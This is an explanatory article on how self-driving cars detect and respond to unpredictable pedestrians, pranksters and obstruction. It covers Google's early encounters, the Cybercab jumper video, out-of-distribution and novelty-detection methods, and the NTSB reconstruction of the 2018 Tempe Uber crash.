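# How self-driving cars handle unpredictable pedestrians and deliberate stunts

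## Strange encounters with Google's test cars and how a self-driving car works

A self-driving car uses sensors, computers and software to do all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, without a human supervising. SAE International, an engineering society, places such cars at Level 4 on its automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, and its project became the company Waymo in December 2016. Most pedestrians behave in ways that the software can anticipate, such as waiting for a light or crossing at a corner at walking pace. But since at least 2014, people have also done very odd things in front of self-driving cars, and a few did so because the car was there.

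### Four encounters

The best-known case took place in Mountain View, California, where Google was testing about 20 cars. One of them encountered an elderly woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the street with a broom. The car "stopped and refused to go farther", according to *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (San Jose Mercury News, 2014). Chris Urmson, the project's director, showed the scene to a TED audience the following year and said the car had slowed down and driven safely (*How a driverless car sees the road*, 2015). The two accounts are consistent if the car slowed before stopping, but neither gives a speed, a distance or the length of the wait.

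Another car met half a dozen people leapfrogging through traffic, as Google described in Waymo's *Scenes from the street, March 2016* (2016). Urmson called it human Frogger, after the 1980s arcade game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road. This car also stopped, according to Vanian's *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (2016), reported from a conference where Urmson played the video.

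There is less detail on the remaining two encounters. Korosec (2016), in *Google at SXSW*, lists a naked man who ran out to look at the car and, separately, "some dude" who came out of nowhere, rolled onto the hood and ran away. Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus* also treats them as separate incidents. The Washington Post (2016) reports that the naked man leaped onto the vehicle, which probably conflates the two. It is unclear what the car did in either case. Vanian gives a man without pants as an example of someone who suddenly jumps out, and paraphrases Urmson as explaining that the car can spot the problem and "brake or steer out of the way". This describes the car's ability but doesn't establish whether it braked, steered or did neither on the day.

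Google's cars reportedly stopped for the duck and for the leapfroggers. The man on the hood is a different case because waiting can't prevent contact once someone has thrown himself at a car. Earlier caution can at most ensure that the car is slow or stationary when he lands.

### Urmson's explanation

Urmson had led the technical side of the project since 2009. According to Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, he was previously director of technology for the team that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US defence agency's competition for driverless vehicles. At a symposium near Detroit in 2015, he said that he would never have come up with the duck scenario, however long he thought, and that the driver's handbook has no rule for it. Government Technology quotes him as saying that the car needs to be able to determine that "this is weird.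 I'm just going to chill out here".

In a talk at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, scheduled for 11 March (SXSW, 2016), he called the idea "anomaly detection". The cars can register something as out of the ordinary without identifying it. They then slow down, let the situation play out and continue, according to Korosec's summary of the talk. Google had already published nearly the same rule in Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015): if it is unclear what something is or how it will behave, the car slows to gain time to gather information, and "When in doubt, our cars will stop." The post on the leapfroggers adds that Google gave its cars general abilities to detect road users and unfamiliar objects, along with a lot of varied practice, some of it on a private test track, rather than teaching them particular cases.

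In his TED talk, Urmson argues that a self-driving car can be more cautious than a driver-assistance system, in which a human drives and the software brakes only to prevent a crash. Suppose a pedestrian at the edge of the road might step out, and no algorithm can tell whether they will. The assistance system has to do nothing, because drivers will not put up with a car that brakes for no reason. The self-driving car can slow down, take a better look and respond to what it finds.

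This is slightly oversimplified. Passengers and the drivers behind also dislike needless braking, and Urmson remarks in the same talk that nobody would buy a car that stopped at random. Still, a driving system that controls the speed all the time can slow down early and slightly, whereas an emergency braking system has few options between doing nothing and braking hard.

The press treated the explanation as good news. In April 2016, Gizmodo's *What the Hell Are These People Doing Around Google's Self-Driving Cars?* reported that the cars slowed, assessed the situation and generally waited for it to end, "without panicking or taking evasive action". The general claim is that a car can stay safe in an event nobody prepared it for, as long as its driving system detects that the event is unusual, slows the car and waits.

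The encounters are limited evidence for that claim because Google's own project director picked them for public talks, and they are a handful of scenes from more than a million miles of driving. Gizmodo's remark about evasive action is also too strong as a general description of how the cars drove. When a Mercury News reporter rode in one in 2014, it slowed and edged away several times from a cyclist or motorist who had come too close.

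Google's engineers knew that waiting also had drawbacks. Government Technology observed that a human driver might watch the woman and the duck and go when an opening appeared, while the Google car would wait until its sensors detected nothing in the way. In 2014 Google's researchers admitted that their cars could still get stuck in situations they could not handle and shut down. When that happened, a researcher took the wheel and pressed the accelerator.

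### The four steps of driving

Driving software repeats a cycle of sensing, predicting, planning and controlling. Urmson put the rate at about ten decisions per second, or roughly a thousand per mile.

**Sensing** determines where the car is and what is around it. Google's software found the car's position by matching sensor data to a detailed stored map, then added whatever the sensors detected at that moment, such as other vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic cones. The test cars in 2014 were Lexus hybrids carrying video cameras, radar and a laser on the roof.

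- Cameras record light, and so capture colour and fine detail: a red signal, a brake light, a police officer's raised hand. An ordinary camera does not measure distance, which software has to estimate from the image, and darkness or glare degrades the picture.
- Lidar, the rooftop laser, sends out pulses of light and times the echoes. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by the round-trip time, divided by two, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. A great many such points together give the three-dimensional outline of an object, by day or night.
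- Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is much coarser, but it copes better with rain and fog, and it measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. With a typical car radar at 77 gigahertz, a person walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second shifts the echo by about 770 hertz. Someone crossing at a right angle produces hardly any shift, so for a pedestrian stepping out from the side the software relies more on how the person's position changes from one reading to the next.

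The overlap between sensors is useful in strange events because lidar and radar can return an echo from a solid object in the road whether or not the software can identify it.

**Predicting** means estimating where everything will be over the next few seconds. Google's software sorted moving objects into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, then applied a model of how each kind moves. The team had built these models from recordings of hundreds of thousands of road users. For example, a cyclist approaching a parked car will probably swing out around it, and a truck in a blocked lane will probably change lanes. A bad prediction can cause a crash even when the sensors work perfectly. On 14 February 2016, one of Google's cars hit a city bus at about two miles per hour. According to Urmson in The Next Web's *Google’s self-driving car for purchase?* (2016), the car and the bus driver had made different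 assumptions about what would happen next.

**Planning** means choosing a path and speed based on the predictions. The software that does this, the planner, looks for a trajectory that makes progress while avoiding the places where other road users are likely to be. The more things a pedestrian might do, the fewer such trajectories there are.

**Controlling** means carrying out the plan by steering, braking and accelerating. Urmson joked that it comes down to two numbers.

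One of his videos shows the whole cycle. A Google car is waiting at a red light next to two cars with human drivers. A cyclist approaching on the cross street is not yet visible in the camera picture, but the lidar has returned a few points from around the corner, and the software has marked them as a cyclist. The cyclist's light goes from yellow to red, and the Google car's light turns green. The software predicts from the cyclist's movement that he will ride straight through, so the planner keeps the car where it is. The two human drivers pull forward, and the cyclist has to swerve around them.

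Running a red light is a common offence, and the models had data on plenty of cyclists. The woman with the broom was harder to predict. The sensors probably had little trouble detecting her, since a person in a wheelchair is a large, slow object in plain view, but hardly anything in the recorded behaviour of pedestrians or vehicles would show where someone circling after a duck will be in three seconds. Without a reliable prediction, the planner had few safe options other than driving slowly or stopping. It could do either because the car was on a city street and the woman was not rushing at it.

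### From safety drivers to empty front seats

All of these encounters happened during testing, when Google's cars on public roads carried a safety driver, a person who can take over from the driving system. California required someone on board who could take control in an emergency. On the 2014 press ride, one Google employee sat in front, ready to grab the wheel, while another watched data on how the car was reacting. A safety driver can prevent a crash if there is time to react, but in an odd situation like the duck chase, the driver is more likely to be needed to end a wait that has gone on too long.

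Today's robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry paying passengers, have nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) describes Waymo's service as operating without a human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". But a car that has no clear way to proceed can request remote assistance from a person, who looks through its cameras and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a path. The driving system still steers and brakes. Remote assistance can help a car that has already stopped for something confusing, but it is far too slow to help in the second before a man lands on the hood. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) lists remote operators among the things Waymo needs to expand.

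Testing still involves safety drivers. In July 2026, Waymo was running a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, while preparing to send cars out in four more cities without a specialist.

By March 2016, Google's cars had driven themselves a little over 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance and estimates that human drivers would have had 93. The comparison covers all such crashes and does not separate out those involving odd behaviour. The fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans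 to quintuple its fleet*.

Rivers describes two recalls, both involving unusual situations. The first concerns robotaxis that drove into closed freeway lanes, in eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026 that caused no injuries. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips across the country while it works on a remedy. The second concerns people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem by 6 November.

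## Kinds of unpredictable behaviour: mistake, oddity, stunt and obstruction

A child who runs into the road after a ball and a man who jumps into it to test a robotaxi can make almost the same movement. But they act differently afterwards, and slowing down and waiting is more likely to resolve one situation than the other. Most cases can be classified by whether the person intends to affect the car and whether they adapt to what it does.

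| Kind | Intends to affect the car? | Adapts to what the car does? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | No | Only to get clear of it | A child who runs out |
| Oddity | No | Little or not at all | The woman chasing the duck |
| Stunt | Yes, for fun or to see how it reacts | Sometimes, for instance by trying again | The leapfroggers |
| Obstruction | Yes, to keep it stopped | Yes, by staying put or moving to block it again | A man who stands in front to hold the car |

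The two questions barely separate a mistake from an oddity, because in both cases the person's purpose has nothing to do with the car. The difference is that the child would have stayed on the sidewalk if he had noticed the car, whereas the woman with the broom was in the street deliberately. Counting the behaviour of Google's leapfroggers as a stunt assumes they were performing for the car. If they would have done the same in any traffic, it was an oddity.

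Whether people adapt to the car's behaviour affects whether waiting works. A duck chase ends on its own, whatever the car does. A prankster usually loses interest, although a car that stops every time also gives him the reaction he wanted. Someone who wants to hold the car in place can keep standing in its way.

People were drawing a similar distinction years ago. Stern wrote *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* after police in Chandler, Arizona, had recorded more than 20 incidents of people attacking or menacing Waymo's test cars. The list includes a stunt called the "feint", in which a pedestrian steps out, or nearly does, to test the car's reflexes. It also includes obstruction, in which people trap a car by standing in its way or putting cones around it.

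### Hard cases

A drunk pedestrian may stagger off the kerb by mistake or jump out as a stunt to see whether the car will stop, so drunkenness doesn't determine which kind of behaviour it is. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls a series of videos from Kyle Vogt, founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, of people jumping in front of self-driving cars. Herger is willing to excuse some of them because of the late hour and their blood alcohol levels. Alcohol may explain a jumper's poor judgement without changing his aim, and it makes him less likely to get out of the way in time.

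A street performer who juggles in front of the cars at a red light is an oddity, even if the first car in line is self-driving, because he is performing for anyone who might pay. If he moves closer to see what the car will do, his behaviour becomes a stunt.

Some protests count as obstruction and others don't. A march that fills a street stops all traffic, and the marchers may not care that one of the cars has no driver. NPR (2023) described a protest in San Francisco in which two masked people ran up to a driverless car, set a traffic cone on its hood and left on e-bikes once it had frozen. That is obstruction even though neither of them stayed to adapt to what the car did, because the cone kept it stopped until someone took it off. Purpose therefore counts for more than adaptation when the two suggest different categories. The Autopian reported that a man stood in front of a Waymo to ask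 its passenger for her phone number. This is also obstruction, because he kept the car from moving to get her attention.

A police officer directing traffic is the most awkward case for the definitions. She intends to stop the car and adapts to what it does, so by the two questions alone she would be committing obstruction. The definition needs an exception for people with authority to direct traffic, whom the car should obey. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which presents a driving simulation built from dashcam videos, lists officers' gestures and workers with stop and slow paddles among the rare behaviours found around roadworks. Software may struggle to apply the exception, because a prankster in a reflective vest can look like a road worker.

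### Griefing a car that seems to have no driver

Researchers at Stanford hid a car's driver to study how people treat driverless cars before many such cars existed. This is a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a concealed person operates a machine that participants believe is automatic. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, took the idea from a YouTube prank. The driver wore a car seat costume made of wire mesh, papier-mâché and an ordinary seat cover, with see-through black fabric around the head, and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The team also put a fake lidar on the roof and stickers on the doors. A coordinator radioed the driver when to set off, so that the car would reach a campus crosswalk just as a pedestrian was about to cross. Of the 30 people the team interviewed afterwards, 26 believed the car was driving itself.

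*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) draws on five studies of this type, carried out in three countries over four years. The researchers observed ten instances of "griefing", which ranged from playful to aggressive. The term comes from online games, where it means deliberately harassing other players by using the game's structure or physics in unintended ways. They chose it over "bullying" because some of the people meant nothing violent or demeaning, though anything that delays a car could be a problem for its developer and passengers. Griefing covers most stunts and all obstruction. Liu (2022), in a webinar on whether drivers are more willing to bully automated vehicles than other human drivers, defines "bullying" as improper or violent behaviour meant to cause damage or impede another vehicle.

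The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* describes playful behaviour seen in related fieldwork. In Mexico City, some pedestrians walked directly in front of the car or nudged their friends towards it. In more rural Colima, people were more likely to let the car go first. Nudging complicates classification by intent, because the friend who ends up in front of the car didn't intend to be there.

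The ten instances show that griefing takes various forms, but not how common it is. The 67 encounters that Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed suggest that it was uncommon. Nearly everyone crossed normally, and two people walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it, on a day when the driver was deliberately restarting after a full stop. None of the behaviour they describe amounts to griefing. Even so, zero cases in 67 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5 percent, and a robotaxi in a busy city passes many pedestrians. The encounters also took place on a Silicon Valley campus in 2015, when a car with an empty driver's seat was a novelty.

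Moore and colleagues propose design principles to counter griefing, but they call them speculative and offer them to stimulate discussion. They think the behaviour may subside naturally, but don't know how long that would take. Earlier, Rothenbücher and colleagues suggested visible or audible warnings for people who come too close while the car is at an intersection. A warning could work on someone who is merely curious, but someone performing a stunt might enjoy setting it off.

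### The man behind the pole

The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Paid rides began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and within a week a 25-second video of a man jumping in front of one was circulating online. The video passed 1.3 million views in a day, according to Lautier in *Cet homme s'amuse à se jeter devant un Cybercab*.

A man waits behind a pole with a phone in his hand. As a Tesla Cybercab reaches him, he jumps into the street, and the car stops. It had to brake rather hard, according to the Dutch magazine Autovisie's *Tesla Cybercab vs. kinderachtige idioot*. Carscoops' *PSA* infers that he was hiding to see whether the car would detect him and stop at the last minute. This stunt is fairly demanding for the car because the pole limits how early its sensors can see him clearly. The man only has to adapt to the car's driving by timing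 his jump.

He then runs alongside the car and jumps out again as it picks up speed, and the car stops again. This is still a stunt, since he seems to want a reaction rather than to hold the car in place. But he is now adapting to the car by jumping out when it starts to leave. If he had kept this up for ten minutes, it would have been hard to tell from obstruction.

Accounts differ on the last attempt. Lautier counts three jumps and three stops, but Carscoops reports that the man did not step onto the street the final time and the car stopped anyway, which would make it a feint. The video can't show whether the car stopped because the man was moving towards the kerb or because the software took account of his earlier jumps. Either reason would be sensible, and a human driver would probably have hesitated too.

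The danger to other traffic was behind the Cybercab, where a blue Jeep got stuck before changing lanes and passing. Nobody was hurt, but an inattentive driver could have hit the stationary car, and a hurried lane change puts people in the next lane at some risk. Unlike the man, the Jeep's driver and any passenger in the Cybercab had not chosen to take a risk.

The car did well, but the clip is weak evidence of how much margin it had. It shows one man in daylight, and the car's speed and distance from him are unknown. Herger points out that physics and braking distances apply to self-driving cars too. If the man had jumped late enough, no software could have stopped the car in time.

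### What the car can observe

A driving system can measure a person's position, speed and perhaps the direction they are facing, but it usually can't observe why they are there. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a survey of research, warned that people might step in front of self-driving cars to interrupt their operation or force them onto another route. It suggested that understanding these people's true intentions would help the car act accordingly.

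Distinguishing these kinds of behaviour helps mostly after the first few seconds. When someone enters the road, a child and a prankster are equally easy to injure, so the car should first respond to both in the same way, by slowing down, leaving room, and stopping if the path isn't clear. Treating a child as a prankster is also a far worse error than the reverse, because the car may kill the child if it continues on the assumption that he will jump back. Treating a prankster as a child delays the car by a few seconds and adds some risk of a rear-end collision, which at city speeds is usually much less serious than hitting a pedestrian.

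Evidence about intent builds up over time, for example when the same man jumps out three times as the car pulls away, or when someone stays in front of it for two minutes. The driving system can use this evidence to decide when to move again or whether to request remote assistance, but it would not justify braking any less if the man jumped out a fourth time.

### Out-of-distribution events

Whether a system's training has prepared it for an event is a separate question from what the person intended. Machine learning systems learn from examples, and engineers describe the examples as samples from a distribution, meaning a pattern of how often each sort of input occurs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the definition in symbols. If X is the set of all possible inputs and X_id is the in-distribution set, then the out-of-distribution inputs are everything else:

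X_ood = X \ X_id

An out-of-distribution event is a situation on the road that falls outside X_id, the set of inputs that are likely enough under a particular system's training distribution. Someone has to decide how likely is enough, so the boundary is partly a choice. The same event can be out-of-distribution for one company's cars and in-distribution for another's. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle trained only on urban data that encounters off-road terrain.

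The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes two main ways inputs can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same, as when a pedestrian wears a gorilla suit. In a semantic shift, something belongs to a category that was absent from training. The duck chase fits neither description neatly, because the unfamiliar part was the woman's movement.

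**Rare events in the training data.** The long tail consists of the many kinds of event that are each rare but together are common. Each extra hour of driving mostly records ordinary scenes, as *Dash2Sim* explains, so rare events become more and more expensive to collect. They can still be collected, however. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a thousand nine-second scenarios, many of them selected because they show rare events such as accidents and road closures. Half of the scenarios are for training, so a system can be trained on rare events. The dataset even counts driving at night as long-tail, because 88 percent of its scenarios take place by day.

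An event that happens once in ten million miles should happen about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. If the engineers add those cases to the training data, the event is in-distribution even though it is rare.

Novelty is also different from danger. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) calls a scenario "risky" if it was present in training but could still end in a collision, and "novel" if it was absent from training but carries no extra collision risk. A child running into the road is probably risky in this sense, and the duck chase was closer to novel.

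**Ordinary events that the sensors see badly.** A pedestrian on a crosswalk in low sun is doing nothing unusual, but glare may hide her from a camera. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) puts sensor faults in a different layer from events that unfold over time, such as a person breaking a traffic rule. A second type of sensor may solve the glare problem, but it won't help the car interpret an odd event such as a duck chase. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a badly degraded image can be an out-of-distribution input to the software that reads it even when the event in the street is ordinary.

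**An adversary who searches for a weakness.** What defines an adversarial event is how someone chose it, and it may or may not look unusual. This is why statistics from ordinary traffic are a poor guide to it. The failure rate in ordinary traffic is an average:

R = Σ p(x) f(x)

Here p(x) is how often situation x occurs and f(x) is the probability that the car fails in it. A serious weakness adds little to R if the situation rarely occurs by chance. An adversary looks for a situation where f(x) is high and then brings it about, so a low p(x) no longer reduces the risk. Suppose ordinary traffic exposes a weakness once in 100 million miles. A person who knew how to trigger it could produce three cases in an afternoon, about as many as Waymo's whole driverless record would contain.

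*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) runs such a search in simulation, pitting an adversary program against driving software and rewarding the adversary for lowering the software's score. The adversary finds manoeuvres that are less likely than those from a model of ordinary driving, but about as physically realistic. Some cause no collision but leave the simulated car stalled at an intersection, which is roughly what a person trying to obstruct a car wants.

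The man behind the pole was doing a crude version of this search when he tried hiding, then running alongside, then perhaps feinting. But ordinary objects can be enough for an adversary. Researchers at UC Irvine (2022) found that boxes, bicycles, trash cans and traffic cones at the side of the road can make a driverless vehicle stop abruptly. According to Bell, writing for the University of California, Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, thinks vehicles can't tell objects left there by accident from objects left on purpose. Traffic cones are common in training data, so software that looks only for novelty could miss the attack.

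## How the car notices something it has never seen

A driving system can do part of what Urmson called "anomaly detection" by measuring where solid objects are, whatever they are. It can also calculate how poorly a scene fits what its software has learned, which is harder but can detect strange behaviour as well as strange objects.

### Occupied space and recognised objects

Detection means finding that something occupies a particular space, and classification means giving it a label, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". With lidar, detection is usually easier. A pulse that returns from 20 metres away shows that there is a surface at that distance and nothing solid in between. Software can divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and mark each one as occupied, empty or not yet observed. A planner that keeps the car out of occupied voxels will avoid a sofa in the road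 even if the software has no label for sofas.

Neural networks can also learn to build this kind of map, known as an occupancy map, from camera images. The network in *POP-3D* (2024) learned from images paired with lidar scans, so nobody had to label the training data by hand. Once trained, it needs only cameras. The benchmark *Occ3D* (2023) labels objects outside its list of classes "occupied, unknown". Its examples include a dustbin, a shopping cart and a flying banner.

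The car can still miss an unfamiliar object. A network that infers from images which space is occupied may leave out a shape unlike any in its training data. Lidar echoes don't depend on training, but software still has to separate the object's echoes from the road's. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network labelling an armchair on the road as part of the road surface.

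Even a perfect occupancy map may not show where an object will go next, which the car needs to predict to plan its path. Most occupancy maps represent only the present, according to the review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024), although some newer methods also predict future occupancy. If the object's class is unknown, software can assume that it will keep its current velocity, but the error grows quickly. An object that can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in any direction may be 6 metres from its predicted position after two seconds (½ × 3 × 2²), which is more than the width of a traffic lane (about 3.5 metres). Knowing the object's class narrows the possibilities, because a dustbin will probably stay where it is and an adult on foot has a limited top speed.

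Forecasts can also fail for familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement. In 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the two trucks kept facing different directions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adds that the pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup did not follow directly behind the tow truck. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo began updating its fleet on 20 December 2023. A system that looked only for strange objects might have missed the problem, because pickups are common on American roads.

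### Four ways to score novelty

To respond to something unfamiliar, the car's software needs a number for how unfamiliar it is. Researchers have proposed many such novelty scores, and most belong to one of four families.

The simplest uses the classifier's confidence. A classifier usually ends by assigning each known class a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed treating an input as suspect when even the highest probability is low:

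novelty(x) = 1 − max_k p(y = k | x)

In words, the score is one minus the probability of the most likely class k, given the input x. If the classifier gives 40 percent to pedestrian, 35 to cyclist and 25 to vehicle, the score is 0.6. The score takes very little computation, and according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it was still a hard baseline to beat. Its weakness is that the classifier has to divide an unknown object's probability among the known classes, and it can give most of it to one of them. The 2016 paper warned that the probability is misleading when viewed in isolation. In an example from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), a network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty.

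Another approach looks inside the network. Before it assigns a class, a network converts the input into a list of numbers called features, written h(x), and inputs of the same class tend to have similar features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures how far a new input lies from the nearest class:

novelty(x) = min_k (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

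Here μ_k is the average of the features for class k in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary around those averages. The result, called the squared Mahalanobis distance, measures deviations relative to the normal variation. With a single feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If pedestrians average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9, provided no other class is closer. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that the formula assumes every class forms a bell-shaped cluster with the same spread, which real features may not do. A network may also have learned to ignore the details that make an object strange, and the object will then fall near a familiar cluster.

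Engineers can also train several networks separately and compare their answers, which should agree on familiar inputs and may diverge on unfamiliar ones. A common formula for the disagreement among M networks is:

disagreement(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and p̄ is the average of the networks' predictions. The disagreement score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose three networks are each certain what an object is, but one predicts a pedestrian, one a cyclist and one a vehicle. Each prediction has an entropy of zero, but the average gives each class a probability of one third, so the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If all three networks are unsure but give the same probabilities, the score is zero. Running three networks takes about three times as much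 computing as running one, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

Confidence, feature distance and disagreement usually assess what an object looks like. But the strange part of the leapfrogging and the duck chase was the movement, which calls for a score based on the forecast. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, who work at Waymo, compare a road user's position with a forecast that the software made a second or so earlier. The basic measure comes from information theory:

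surprise(x) = −ln P(x)

Surprise is −ln P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to what then happened. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Suppose the forecast gives a pedestrian a 90 percent chance of walking on, a 9 percent chance of stopping and a 1 percent chance of leaping forward over a friend. The surprise would be about 0.1 nats for walking on, 2.4 for stopping and 4.6 for leaping.

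If the software also gives the next leap a 1 percent chance, the two leaps together add up to 9.2 nats of surprise. But if it adjusts its forecast and gives the next leap a 30 percent chance, that leap adds only 1.2 nats. The surprise falls because the leaping has become predictable, but the street is still full of people leapfrogging, so a falling score alone is a poor reason to speed up.

Plain surprise can also be high when nothing odd has happened. If a forecast spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible outcomes, every outcome scores 4.6 nats, even one that nobody would find odd. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose alternatives, including one called Residual Information, that are meant to stay near zero when nothing surprising happens. They demonstrate their measures on two recorded events, a car cutting in and a car braking abruptly during a right turn. The scores peak at about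 the right moments, but the researchers chose both events because they were surprising, so the demonstration can't show how often the scores would peak when nothing surprising happens. Neither event involves a pedestrian. The researchers suggest using the measures to identify traffic conflicts, model reaction times and evaluate driving, which are less demanding tasks than deciding when a moving car should brake.

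### False alarms and misses

To turn a novelty score into an alarm, someone has to set a threshold, usually written γ. The software treats an input as unusual if its score is above γ. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms.

A car on a busy street might calculate a surprise score for each of 30 pedestrians once a second, using forecasts that are accurate on average. If each score has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the alarm threshold in normal traffic, there will be a false alarm about every three seconds. Raising the threshold to cut that chance to 0.01 percent reduces false alarms to one every five or six minutes. But if the two thresholds are 4.6 and 9.2 nats, the higher one will miss the first leap in the example. The software could wait for the second leap and add the scores together, but this would delay detection by the time between the leaps.

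The problem is similar for strange objects. To build the STU dataset, Nekrasov and colleagues drove a vehicle with eight cameras and a high-resolution lidar past objects that don't appear in the training data, such as chairs, buckets and a surfboard. They recorded 70 sequences, 68 of them staged on quiet roads while spotters watched for traffic. A lidar scan in this dataset typically contains about 100,000 points, and only a few dozen of them belong to a strange object.

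They then adapted five existing methods to the lidar data. The best, an ensemble of three networks, had an average precision of only 5 percent. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged points that belong to unknown objects, averaged over different thresholds. With the threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of the unknown points, the ensemble also flagged 58 percent of the ordinary ones.

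Li and colleagues raised the average precision to 61 percent in 2026. One of their methods creates practice anomalies by raising part of a road patch in a lidar scan into a random smooth lump. The network learns to separate these lumps from known classes without memorising particular objects. They also adjust the novelty score to account for classes, such as road and building, that have far more points than others.

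At the threshold that catches 95 percent of the unknown points, the method flags 3.3 percent of the ordinary ones. This is a big improvement, but a scan of 100,000 points would still produce about 3,300 false alarms alongside a few dozen correct ones. A stricter threshold would remove many false alarms but miss more of the object.

The results for whole objects are less impressive. On the hidden test set, the method correctly outlined about 26 percent of the unknown objects, roughly the same as a simple confidence score, but it reported far fewer objects that weren't there. The 26 percent figure probably understates the method's practical value, because an outline counts as correct only if it overlaps sufficiently with the true one, and a planner could brake for a badly outlined chair. However, the benchmark counts only objects within 50 metres, which a car at 45 mph covers in about two and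 a half seconds. It also leaves out unusual behaviour, so a high score would be little evidence of how well the method handles leapfroggers.

False alarms can cause crashes. In April 2024, a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a test vehicle belonging to the robotaxi company Zoox. According to a recall document from NHTSA, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Google's engineers had faced a milder version of this problem. Korosec reported that Urmson said in 2016 that he wanted the cars to stay extremely cautious but stop reacting to threats that weren't there.

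A car that slows only slightly in response to a weak alarm does little harm if the alarm is false. Uber's engineers instead dealt with false alarms by building a delay into the software's response to emergencies.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with a safety driver at the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did almost second by second.

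The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the software repeatedly changed how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
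| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing labels were so harmful because each change made the software discard the object's motion history and treat it as a new object. At an ordinary walking pace, the woman would have moved about six metres across the road between the first detection and the last line of the table. A record of those positions would have shown her heading steadily towards the car's lane.

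The software then made assumptions about her movement based on the label. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would travel alongside the car, because vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane normally follow the lane. The software predicted no goal for objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

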